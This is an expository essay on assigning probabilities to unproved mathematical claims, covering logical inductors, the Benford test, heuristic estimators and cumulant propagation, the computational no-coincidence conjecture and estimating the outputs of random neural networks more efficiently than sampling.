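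A trader exploits the prices if its losses never exceed some fixed amount, on any day and in any world open on that day, but its gains have no such limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 30, the trader has risked less than $15 by then, and it goes on to gain 50 cents a day without end. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

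*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that the simpler rule of paying traders only when a proof appears would make prices measure whether a sentence is provable. Shares in an undecidable sentence and in its negation would both be worthless, although one of the two sentences must be true. If shares are instead valued in each world, exactly one of the two is worth $1 in any given world, so a trader can profit whenever their prices don't add up to $1.

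Worlds also let a trader profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader spends $5 on ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each. When "A or B" appears on the list, those shares are worth at least $10 in every open world.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm calculates the traders' orders in advance and chooses prices that leave them almost nothing to gain. This is easy with one trader and one sentence. Suppose the trader buys 0.9 − p shares when the price is p dollars, and sells when this number is negative. The algorithm sets the price at 90 cents, and the trader does nothing. If the trader instead buys a share whatever the price, the algorithm charges $1, and a share bought for $1 can never make a profit.

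With many sentences, the order for each one can depend on the prices of all the others, so correcting one price may upset another. Garrabrant and colleagues get round this with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Imagine adjusting every price at once by the rule

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered))

where a sale counts as a negative order. The rule turns any list of prices between 0 and 1 into another such list, and it does so without jumps because the orders have none. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one list stays exactly as it was. At those prices, if the trader is buying a sentence, its price must already be $1, since otherwise the rule would raise it. If the trader is selling a sentence, its price must be 0. Neither trade can make money in any world.

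The theorem doesn't give a way to calculate these prices exactly, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds one at which the trader's gain on day n is at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the trader's total gain never exceeds $1.

The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one. It lists every pair of a program and a time limit, such as n² or 5n³ steps. If a program fails to produce a valid order within its limit, it places no order that day. Every efficient trader appears in this list, and trader number k starts trading on day k.

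Some of these traders would lose without limit, so the algorithm runs each of them with a budget. A version of trader k with a budget of b dollars shrinks any order that could take its losses beyond b in an open world. The algorithm includes a version for every whole-number budget and multiplies its orders by 2^(−k−b). The most that all the versions can lose together is then

the sum over all k and b of 2^(−k−b) × b = $2

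Suppose some efficient trader could exploit the prices. One of its versions has a budget large enough never to restrict it, so that version would also gain without limit. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of those gains and lose at most $2 on everything else, so it too would gain without limit. But the prices limit its gains to $1, so no efficient trader can exploit them.

The same arithmetic puts only a loose limit on a trader's winnings. Trader number k, with a budget of b dollars, can win at most about 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader number 100 with a budget of $1, that limit is about 8 × 10^30 dollars.

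Prices come to reflect experience as traders win and lose money. Suppose, for example, that at a price of p dollars, one trader with weight 1/2 orders 0.9 − p shares of each sentence on some topic, and another with weight 1/4 orders 0.3 − p. Their orders cancel at 70 cents, the average of their opinions with the first counted twice. If most of the sentences turn out false, the first trader uses up its budget and stops trading, and the price of the next sentence falls to 30 cents.

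### A trader that buys hard theorems

Suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but arithmetic cannot prove that it always does. Let sentence n be "for input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2". Each sentence is provable, because one can run the program on that input. But the program takes longer on larger inputs, and in this example the proof of sentence n reaches the list only on day 10^n.

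Suppose the price of sentence n on day n is always 80 cents. A trader buys a share of sentence 1 on day 1 and waits. On day 10 the proof appears, the share is worth $1 in every open world, and the trader has gained 20 cents. It then buys sentence 10 and waits until day 10^10. It never has more than 80 cents at stake, and if it keeps going, its gains have no limit. (To avoid jumps, it could buy a full share at 80 cents, none at 90 cents and part of a share in between.)

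A logical inductor can't have such prices. In the algorithm, this trader can keep buying at 80 cents only if others keep selling to it, and the sellers lose 20 cents on each share when the proof arrives. After weighting, all the other traders together can lose at most $2, so the sales must stop. From then on, the orders cancel only at a price where this trader buys less than a full share. Other traders do the same at 90 cents, 99 cents and so on, so the price of sentence n on day n must approach $1.

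Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every sequence of theorems that a program can write out quickly, however long the proofs are. The prices get ahead of the proofs, and their lead grows if the proofs keep getting longer. The result isn't limited to checking sentence n on day n. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form a sequence that a program can write out quickly, so the same result eventually covers two new sentences a day, or n² of them by day n.

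Garrabrant and colleagues compare the prices to the opinions of the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to trust the next one before he could prove it. The comparison makes the theorem seem somewhat stronger than it is, because the market can learn very slowly. The trader in the example makes its third 20 cents on a day whose number has ten billion and one digits. The researchers say they chose such traders to keep the proofs short, and that cleverer ones would profit sooner, but they give no general limit on how long the prices can stay wrong.

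The theorem also covers any question that a fast program can answer. A program can test whether an n-digit number is prime, and the number of steps it takes grows like a power of n. If the nth number on a list has n digits, the price of "this number is prime" must approach $1 for the primes and $0 for the others. An intermediate credence such as Gowers's 7% can last only where the traders have no quick way to find the answer.

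### The Benford test

An earlier paper, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015), proposed a test for such cases using a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extraordinarily fast. The first number is 3^3 = 27, the second is 3^(3^3), about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Nobody is ever likely to learn the third number's first digit, but we can still ask how likely it is to be a 1.

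About 30.1% of ordinary powers of 3 begin with a 1. A number begins with a 1 when the part of its base-10 logarithm after the decimal point is less than log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. Each multiplication by 3 adds about 0.477 to the logarithm, which in the long run spreads the decimal parts evenly between 0 and 1. Of the first twenty powers, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, six begin with a 1. This is an example of Benford's law, which gives the frequencies of first digits in many naturally occurring sets of numbers.

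An algorithm passes the Benford test if its credence that the nth tower in the fast-growing sequence begins with a 1 approaches log₁₀ 2 as n increases. It must also answer within a time limit far too short to calculate the tower. Log₁₀ 2 is the right answer only if the towers follow the same law as ordinary powers of 3 and there is no quick way to pick out a group of towers that begin with a 1 more or less often than the rest. Nobody has proved either assumption.

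One could pass by writing 0.301 into the program. The 2015 paper therefore also sets a general version of the test, in which the algorithm has to find the right frequency for every simple sequence of provable or refutable sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. Its authors give an algorithm that passes. To judge a sentence, the algorithm considers short programs that each pick out a class of sentences containing it. It rates a candidate credence P against two such programs, X and Y, by the larger of two numbers, where a lower rating is better:

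- the length of X
- |F − P| × √Q / (length of Y × √(ln ln Q))

Here Q is the number of already settled sentences that both X and Y pick out, and F is the fraction of them that are true. The square roots allow for how far real coin tosses would stray from their average. For each Y, the algorithm looks for the X that gives P the best rating. It then scores P by the worst of these ratings and chooses the P with the best score.

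This is one way to decide which claims to count as alike, the problem that made it hard to say what "probably true" meant for the Riemann hypothesis. A class of claims counts for more if a short program can describe it and it contains many settled cases. But this method helps little with a famous conjecture that doesn't belong to a simple sequence of similar claims that have been settled.

The 2015 paper left open whether one algorithm could pass the general test and also settle on coherent credences for every sentence. Logical inductors do both, with a slightly different definition of what looks random. If the price of each tower's sentence stayed at 50 cents, a trader could sell one share in each, waiting for proofs when it needed to stay within its budget, and gain about 20 cents per share on average. The price of sentence n on day n therefore approaches 30.1 cents. Much later, when the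 proof arrives, the price of that sentence goes to 0 or $1.

The same theorem gives the credence of 1/10 that Good wanted for a distant digit of π. A trader has time to calculate the nth digit by day n, so Garrabrant and colleagues use digits at positions that grow far too fast for any trader to reach, and assume that nobody can predict those digits another way.

### Convergence and coherence

If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one and gain at least 20 cents each time. So every price in a logical inductor eventually settles near a final value. Nobody can swing a price up and down forever by choosing which theorems to prove first, as Demski's troll could with other reasoners.

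The final prices are coherent. Every theorem ends at $1 and every refuted sentence at $0, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the price of "A or B" ends at the sum of their prices. Each of these properties holds because a trader could profit if it failed. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, for example, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day at a profit of 5 cents.

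Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement by itself. A reasoner could give 100% to both "this program prints 0" and "this program prints 1" until the program finished, and still end up with the right credences. Even a reasoner that gives every sentence 0 until someone proves it, and 1 from then on, ends up coherent about everything that arithmetic settles.

An earlier proposal by Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein and others, called inductive coherence, asked for more along the way. It has three conditions:

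1. The credence in a contradiction approaches 0.
2. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of sentences, each of which provably implies the next, then the credence in the nth sentence on day n settles down.
3. If a program can quickly write out groups of three sentences, exactly one of which is provably true in each group, then the three credences in the nth group on day n approach a total of 1.

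The paper proves that these three conditions lead to coherence in the limit. A logical inductor satisfies all three and much more. Suppose that exactly three of the seven sentences in each group are true, but nobody can tell which three. The total of the seven prices in the nth group will then approach $3 as n grows. Prices also come to reflect implications between sentences. For numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, the price of "this number is prime" will eventually be at most slightly above the price of "this number is a sum of two squares". This holds for any list of such numbers that a program can write out quickly, even if the general form of Fermat's theorem, which connects the two claims, never appears on the list of proofs.

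Getting the relationships right is much easier than getting the individual prices right. Seven prices that add up to $3 could all be about 43 cents, and then they wouldn't help anyone identify which sentences are true.

### Calibration

Logical inductors are also well calibrated in a limited sense. In any sequence of provable or refutable sentences that a program can write out quickly, some may be priced close to 80 cents on their assigned day. If there are infinitely many of these and the fraction that are true settles down, it settles close to 80%.

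The fraction of sentences that are true might never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence in which the first sentence concerns one distant digit of π, the next 10 concern a second digit, the next 100 a third, and so on. Every sentence in a group states that the group's digit is even. A reasoner who can't calculate the digits should give each sentence 50%. If the digit for the group of 1,000 is even, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the next digit is odd, no more than 10% of the first 11,111 are. The reasoner will therefore usually look badly calibrated despite having done nothing wrong.

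Mathematical claims often come in groups like this. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, has many consequences, and someone who gives each of them 90% only because the hypothesis seems likely could be right about all of them or wrong about many at once. The theory has a different guarantee for such cases. If a trader can find out how each claim turned out before the next one comes up, which mathematicians seldom can, the average difference between prices and outcomes shrinks to zero, no matter how the claims depend on each other.

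### Sentences about the prices themselves

Arithmetic can describe any program, including the one that sets the prices, so some sentences are about their own prices. One example is "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". If its price that day is 70 cents, the sentence is true and the price was too low, but if the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false and the price was too high.

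Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n approaches 80 cents. It stays so close to 80 cents that the traders cannot tell which side it will fall on, because their orders cannot respond to such tiny differences. The researchers compare this to being asked, by a friend with a precise brain scanner, how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that you will, you should lower your probability, and if you become confident that you won't, you should raise it.

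Prices also match predictions of later prices. If a logical inductor's prices for a sequence of sentences will predictably rise, traders can buy now and sell later, and their buying raises the prices now. A mathematician who expects to be convinced of a lemma by Friday should likewise be nearly convinced of it today. The match holds on average, so a surprising proof can still cause a large change.

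### Undecidable sentences

The price of a sentence ends strictly between 0 and $1 if arithmetic can neither prove nor refute it. If the price were falling towards 0, a trader with $1 could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on, without ever spending more than the dollar. Since nobody can refute the sentence, there is always an open world in which it is true and every share is worth $1, so the trader's possible gains have no limit. A trader selling in the same way prevents the price from rising to $1.

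The theory says little about where in between the price ends. For each logical inductor there is a constant C, greater than zero, such that the final price of any sentence that arithmetic cannot refute is at least

C × 2^(−κ)

where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. Simple sentences therefore keep a larger minimum price. But C can be tiny, and two logical inductors that follow the same list of proofs may end at 10 cents and 90 cents for the same undecidable sentence. The criterion doesn't favour either.

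If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a finite calculation proves each case, so the price on day n of "the nth even number above 2 is a sum of two primes" approaches $1 as n grows. If Peano arithmetic can also prove the conjecture itself, its price will approach $1 too. But if the conjecture is undecidable, its price must settle below $1. This is odd, because a mathematician who learned that it was undecidable would conclude that it was true. If there were an exception, a finite calculation would expose it.

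Gaifman's condition would require the price to approach $1 here too. Garrabrant and colleagues accept not meeting it because no algorithm can do so while also approaching coherence and certainty about the axioms. They describe a similar gap for the claim that Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof with at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction" approaches $1 as n grows. The price of "no proof of any length leads to a contradiction" settles below $1, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that claim about itself.

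### Does all the evidence have to come from one formal system?

A logical inductor's only input is one list of theorems. Mathematicians also rely on analogies, physical reasoning, each other's opinions and a sense of what would be a miracle, and no formal system's proofs seem to account for all of this. A critic can therefore object that the theory describes how to predict what a proof-finding program will output rather than how to judge mathematical claims.

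Part of this objection can be answered. Results of finite calculations are theorems, so the list includes all the numerical evidence people use, such as the tables for Goldbach's conjecture and the checked zeros of the zeta function. The traders can also use any method that fits their time limit. One trader could apply the random model of the primes and bet on how many ways each even number can be written as a sum of two primes. Its predictions would be very good, and the prices would come to reflect them.

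The choice of formal system also matters less than it seems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can add an axiom ψ by replacing the price of each sentence A with a conditional price,

price of "A and ψ" / price of ψ

and that the results form a logical inductor for the enlarged system. Early on, these numbers can be nonsense. If the price of "A and ψ" is 12 cents while the price of ψ is 1 cent, the formula gives 1,200%, and the definition caps it at 100%. In the long run they have all the properties of other logical inductors. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic also comes to trust much stronger systems, such as the usual axioms of set theory, in the sense that it gives almost no chance to their producing a contradiction in any given number of steps.

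Conditioning could also bring in evidence from outside mathematics. If the language is given new symbols for observations, the final prices predict sequences of them at least as well as a standard ideal predictor, up to a constant factor. But somebody still has to choose the axioms and decide how to record an expert's hunch or an analogy as a sentence.

The answer is weakest for claims that the system never proves or disproves. A trader that uses the random model can earn money on individual even numbers, but if Goldbach's conjecture is undecidable, the trader can never earn money from a proof of the conjecture itself. The prices of such claims result from bets that are never settled. For these claims, a mathematician's reasons do seem to be a kind of evidence that the market cannot check.

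### How long is the long run?

All these guarantees describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if every price on day 23 is replaced with 0, because traders can win only a finite amount in a day. The same is true for the first trillion days. For the single claim that 1,006,441 is prime, the theory guarantees only that the price will end at $1. On the day before the proof appears, the price could be 7 cents, 27 cents or zero.

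No program can calculate, for every sentence and margin of error, how long to wait until the price stays within that margin of its final value. Such a program could also calculate the final credences to any number of decimal places, which is impossible for credences that are coherent and certain of Peano arithmetic.

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues is also too slow to use, and they call it impractical themselves. It tries lists of prices one by one, and if the traders place orders on 100 sentences, there are about 10^200 ways to set the prices to the nearest cent. For each list, it has to consider about 10^30 combinations of true and false. Allowing the traders less time, such as n² steps on day n, could speed it up, but the prices might then miss any pattern that takes longer to find.

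Mathematicians need far fewer examples, partly because they choose what to think about. A logical inductor prices every sentence that the traders mention and cannot concentrate on the one that matters for a decision, so it doesn't meet Savage's request for a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. It also does little to explain why a particular credence changes. After Zhang's theorem, for example, the new credence in the twin prime conjecture would be whatever price balanced the traders' orders the next day. In their shorter 2017 account, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is not very transparent and that a more principled account of such changes may be possible.

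The criterion is still a standard reference a decade later. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as one answer to a problem with programs such as FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate too. When its search for proofs is limited, FairBot treats an unproved claim that is almost certainly true the same as an unproved claim with nothing in its favour. It could use credences to distinguish the two, but it would need them on a particular day, and the theorems about logical inductors guarantee nothing about any particular day.

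A different approach is to reason from arguments about the quantity being estimated, as Gowers did when he used the density of primes to arrive at 7%. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts a heuristic estimator, which would reason deductively in this way, with a logical inductor, which reasons inductively by relying on whichever algorithms have predicted well so far.

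## Can rough estimates from heuristic arguments be made into a formal method?

A heuristic argument gives an estimate without proving it, and further information can overturn it. For example, it can estimate how many pairs of twin primes lie below 100 million. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Integrating this from 2 to 100 million gives about 333,530 pairs.

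The two events are not independent, however. As in the Goldbach calculation, the two numbers are always both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate. An odd prime p divides neither of two unrelated numbers with probability (1 − 1/p)². It can never divide both x and x + 2, so it divides neither with probability 1 − 2/p, which is slightly smaller. Each odd prime therefore multiplies the estimate by

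(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

The factor is 3/4 for 3, 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. The factors for all primes, including 2, multiply to about 1.3203.

| Divisors taken into account | Estimated pairs below 100 million |
|---|---|
| None | 333,530 |
| 2 | 667,060 |
| 2 and 3 | 500,295 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 469,027 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 455,998 |
| All primes | 440,368 |
| **Actual count** | **440,312** |

The final estimate is 56 too high, an error of about 0.01%. If the pairs really occurred at random, a difference of several hundred would not have been surprising.

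Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask whether a program could carry out this kind of reasoning by fixed rules, as programs already check proofs. They work at the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety. They start from what they call the presumption of independence. If nobody knows how two quantities are related, one estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages, and revises the estimate when somebody finds a connection. They credit Terence Tao with stating essentially the same rule in 2012.

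### How an estimate can be overturned

The same starting step gives about 333,530 pairs of primes that differ by 1, and infinitely many such pairs with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The argument accounted for chance but missed this connection between the numbers. A proof of the twin prime conjecture is much harder to find than the estimate because it would have to rule out every connection that could stop twin primes from appearing.

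Sometimes the missing connection is hard to see. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers, Christiano and colleagues treat the cubes as randomly scattered with the right density and expect infinitely many solutions, including about three with a and b below a million. There are none in that range, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Careful work shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

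Such dramatic reversals seem rare. Euler conjectured in 1769 that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power, but the random estimate predicts infinitely many exceptions, spaced very far apart. The estimate was right, and the smallest exception, found in 1988, is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Christiano and colleagues also looked at a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments and had no formal standard for a good one.

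### How this differs from sampling

A heuristic argument also differs from trying some cases and assuming that the rest are similar. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the share of whole numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds that 520 do. Someone who assumes that the rest are similar would estimate 52%. Someone who presumes that the numbers are independent, each with a 50% chance of having an even number of prime factors, would correct the estimate only for the numbers already checked, raising it from 50% by about two millionths of a percentage point.

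In this case 50% is very close to the truth, and the extra 20 numbers were luck. But the method can also fail badly. Suppose a program always outputs 1, and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0. After a hundred runs, all with output 1, a sampler would be nearly sure that the average was close to 1, while the estimate from the argument would hardly have moved from 0. The center calls estimates like the one from the argument mechanistic, though it has no formal definition of the word. It expects that there is a reason the program always outputs 1, and that somebody could supply this reason as a further argument, but the sampler has the better estimate until then.

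### What a formal estimator would have to do

A heuristic estimator, as Christiano and colleagues define it, is a program that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments, and outputs a best guess. It doesn't have to find the arguments itself, just as a proof checker doesn't have to find proofs. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator with six properties:

1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
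2. The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
3. If the arguments include a suitable version of a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate of X is at least 0, whatever the other arguments are.
4. An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
6. If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

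The fourth and sixth are informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it connects two quantities. Even the first three rule out some simple proposals. Suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint of the range proved for a quantity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with nothing else known about them. The midpoint for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1/2, so the four estimates sum to 2. But exactly one of the products is 1 and the others are 0, so the total must be 1.

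*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises it to 90.5, and after proofs for all twenty digits it reaches the true value, 78. Before seeing the proof about √101, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90 on average. If it expected 90.5, it should already have moved. In symbols,

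G(G(Y | more arguments) | fewer arguments) = G(Y | fewer arguments)

where G(Y | arguments) is the estimate of Y given those arguments and the larger set includes the smaller one.

An estimator might pass the test trivially by recognising expressions of this form and repeating its current estimate. The paper therefore considers another test, which requires the errors to average out over many similar problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. But for products of correlated, normally distributed quantities, computing a linear estimate that passes is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. For the permanent of a grid of numbers, a formula that passes sometimes gives a negative answer when every number in the grid is positive, although the permanent must then be positive. A more natural formula avoids this but fails the test. The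 paper concludes that this approach is unlikely to succeed.

### Tracking connections with cumulants

Christiano and colleagues' own candidate, cumulant propagation, estimates the average output of a circuit, which is a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. Suppose the inputs u and v are independent random numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the circuit calculates (u + v)(1 + v). The two factors have means 0 and 1, so presuming that they are independent gives 0 × 1 = 0. But both factors contain v, and their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is 1. Adding it gives

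0 × 1 + 1 = 1

which is exactly right. Multiplying out the brackets gives u + uv + v + v², and only v² has an average other than 0.

For a product of three quantities, the method needs one more term:

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X,Y)E[Z] + Cov(X,Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y,Z)E[X] + κ(X,Y,Z)

Here E means the average and Cov the covariance. The last term, κ(X,Y,Z), is the third-order cumulant, the part of the average of XYZ that the means and covariances don't account for. For example, if X and Y are independent fair coin tosses, each worth 1 or −1, and Z is their product, then all the means and covariances are 0. But XYZ is always 1, so the cumulant is 1. Means are first-order cumulants, covariances are second-order cumulants, and larger groups of variables have higher-order cumulants.

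Cumulant propagation goes through the circuit one operation at a time, calculates some of the cumulants from earlier ones, and treats the rest as 0. In this system, an argument is a list of cumulants to track. A longer list takes more time but usually gives a better estimate.

The method satisfies every property on Christiano and colleagues' list except respect for proofs. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, and that nobody has tracked the covariance of X and Z. Treating it as 0 gives

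E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

although a square is never negative. Replacing −1.2 with 0 would throw away the information in the calculation, and estimates would no longer add up properly. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, since X and Z are both close to Y, and this changes the answer to 0.42. One can also avoid the problem by tracking every covariance, which makes the calculation only moderately slower. The same problem arises with higher-order cumulants, and for those Christiano and colleagues knew of no remedy that did not take exponentially longer.

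### Choosing arguments to mislead

A true argument can make a good estimate worse. In the twin prime calculation, allowing for divisibility by 2 raises the estimate from 333,530 to 667,060 and more than doubles its error. Someone who wanted to exaggerate the number of twin primes could present that correction and leave out the others. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues do not require every argument to improve the estimate.

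With twin primes, an honest opponent can repair the damage by pointing out the other divisors. This is not always possible. Consider the infinite sum

f(1)/1^(3/4) + f(2)/2^(3/4) + f(3)/3^(3/4) + …

where each f is 1 or −1, and one can find out which only by calculating it. If the signs behave like coin tosses, the sum is almost certainly finite. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, so a person who reveals only positive terms can push the estimate as high as he likes, and an opponent can then push it as low as she likes. Like the credences that Demski's troll manipulates, the estimate never has to settle.

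Letting two debaters take turns doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose instead that f is 2 a third of the time and −1 the rest of the time, so its average is still 0. The debater who argues for a high value can reveal a 2 on every turn, while the opponent can reveal only a −1, so the estimate grows without limit even though the true sum is almost certainly finite.

A listener could allow for this by considering how each debater chose what to reveal, but a heuristic estimator considers only the arguments. Christiano and colleagues think the problem is limited to badly behaved quantities like these sums. They write that if it also affected ordinary quantities, it would call their whole project into question.

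They also show that no estimator can be right about everything in the long run, even with every possible argument available. Their counterexample is a sentence that is true exactly if some set of arguments would permanently keep the estimator from getting close to certainty about that sentence. If the sentence is true, those arguments would leave the estimator permanently unsure of a truth, and if it is false, further arguments can always bring the estimator back to near-certainty about a falsehood.

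### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The programme depends on surprising patterns having reasons, because no estimator could predict by reasoning a pattern that held for no reason. Christiano and colleagues point to an example from 1853, when Chebyshev noticed that primes leaving a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are usually slightly ahead of those leaving 1. Mathematicians later found a reason. Primes and their powers, taken together, should divide evenly between the two remainders. Squares of odd primes always leave a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves lean towards 3. But a few successes like this cannot show that every such pattern has a reason.

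In February 2025, Eric Neyman proposed a precise version of Gowers's no-coincidence principle in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. His version concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 0s and 1s into a string of the same length and never turn two different strings into the same one. A circuit for strings of length 3n has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

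A circuit that shuffled the strings at random would almost never have this property. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each would have a 1 in 2^n chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. For n = 10, that is about a million inputs with a 1 in 1,024 chance each, so one would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The probability of getting none is about e^(−1,024), or 10^(−445). Some circuits, such as the one that changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0, do have the property for an obvious reason.

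According to the conjecture, there is a fast program V that reads a circuit and a hint, and then accepts or rejects the circuit, in such a way that:

- for every circuit with property P, some reasonably short hint makes V accept it
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such hint exists.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the time and the length grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. The hint acts as a heuristic argument. It has to contain enough information about the circuit's structure to make the property plausible, but it doesn't have to be a proof, so V may accept some circuits that lack the property.

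An earlier version used circuits with a single output, and the surprising property was that the output is always 1. But V could test for this without a hint by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Sampling doesn't help with property P, because when n is 100, only about one in 2^100 of the relevant inputs to a typical circuit would show that the property fails.

### Attempts to settle the conjecture

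If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP. Most theorists doubt that NP = co-NP, which would mean, for example, that whenever a 3-SAT problem has no solution, there is a short proof of this. The actual conjecture is much weaker, but it would still be very hard to refute. If NP = co-NP, the conjecture is true as long as nearly all random circuits lack property P. Jacob Hilton of the center has said that they very likely do, and that he and his colleagues would have to abandon the conjecture if they did not. Assuming they do, refuting the conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ co-NP, and hence that P ≠ NP.

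Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably undecidable from the usual axioms of set theory, since a proof would have to show that no circuit has the property by chance. The center could still find a program V that seems to work. Neyman also warns that the conjecture may be true for an unsatisfying reason, such as another clever use of sampling.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, given an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms. The sceptical notes in *refuting NCP* try to refute some variants, though according to a later edit these attempts don't count. Their author expects the principle to hold for many systems with short descriptions, but not in general.

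In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) suggest replacing circuits with neural networks. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by a grid of numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that in very wide networks with random weights, the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent exactly when the function applied to the sums is not a straight line and averages 0 over normally distributed inputs. Such a network gives a clear standard for what would happen by chance, which is needed to call something a coincidence.

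A pattern is also less surprising when there are many others one could have looked for. Hilton proposes measuring how many there are by the length of the pattern's description. There are 1,024 descriptions of 10 bits, so if each describes something with a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them should come true without any special reason. Only a large excess over that number would need explaining. This gives a definite threshold for a coincidence, which Gowers's principle lacks, but the length of a description still depends on the choice of language.

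### Competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center hopes to use heuristic estimators to find out how often a trained AI model would do something catastrophic. Sampling works poorly for this if the catastrophe is rare. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it directly would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the estimates.

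That 2025 article also sets a standard for success, the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator can match the accuracy of sampling in about the same time, if given a short explanation of the particular network's structure. In the first version of the principle, the explanation could simply state the answer. The revised version therefore requires the estimator to use a single explanation to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

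In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) beat this standard for one simple kind of network, which has random weights and the same number of units, n, in every layer. They estimate a given network's average output over normally distributed random inputs. Sampling does this by running many inputs through the network and averaging the results. Wu and colleagues instead start with the cumulants of the inputs, up to some maximum order K, and calculate each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

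They prove that for a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^K as the network's width n grows. With K = 3, doubling the width cuts the error to about an eighth. Reaching a small squared error ε² takes time proportional to n²/ε² with sampling and n/ε² with their best method. The proof covers networks whose simple functions are polynomials, but most of their experiments used the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

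In their experiments, Wu and colleagues took the average of about 17 billion samples as the true answer. For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions of their method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Comparing by arithmetic operations also somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because a small share of those operations took up most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect better software to fix this.

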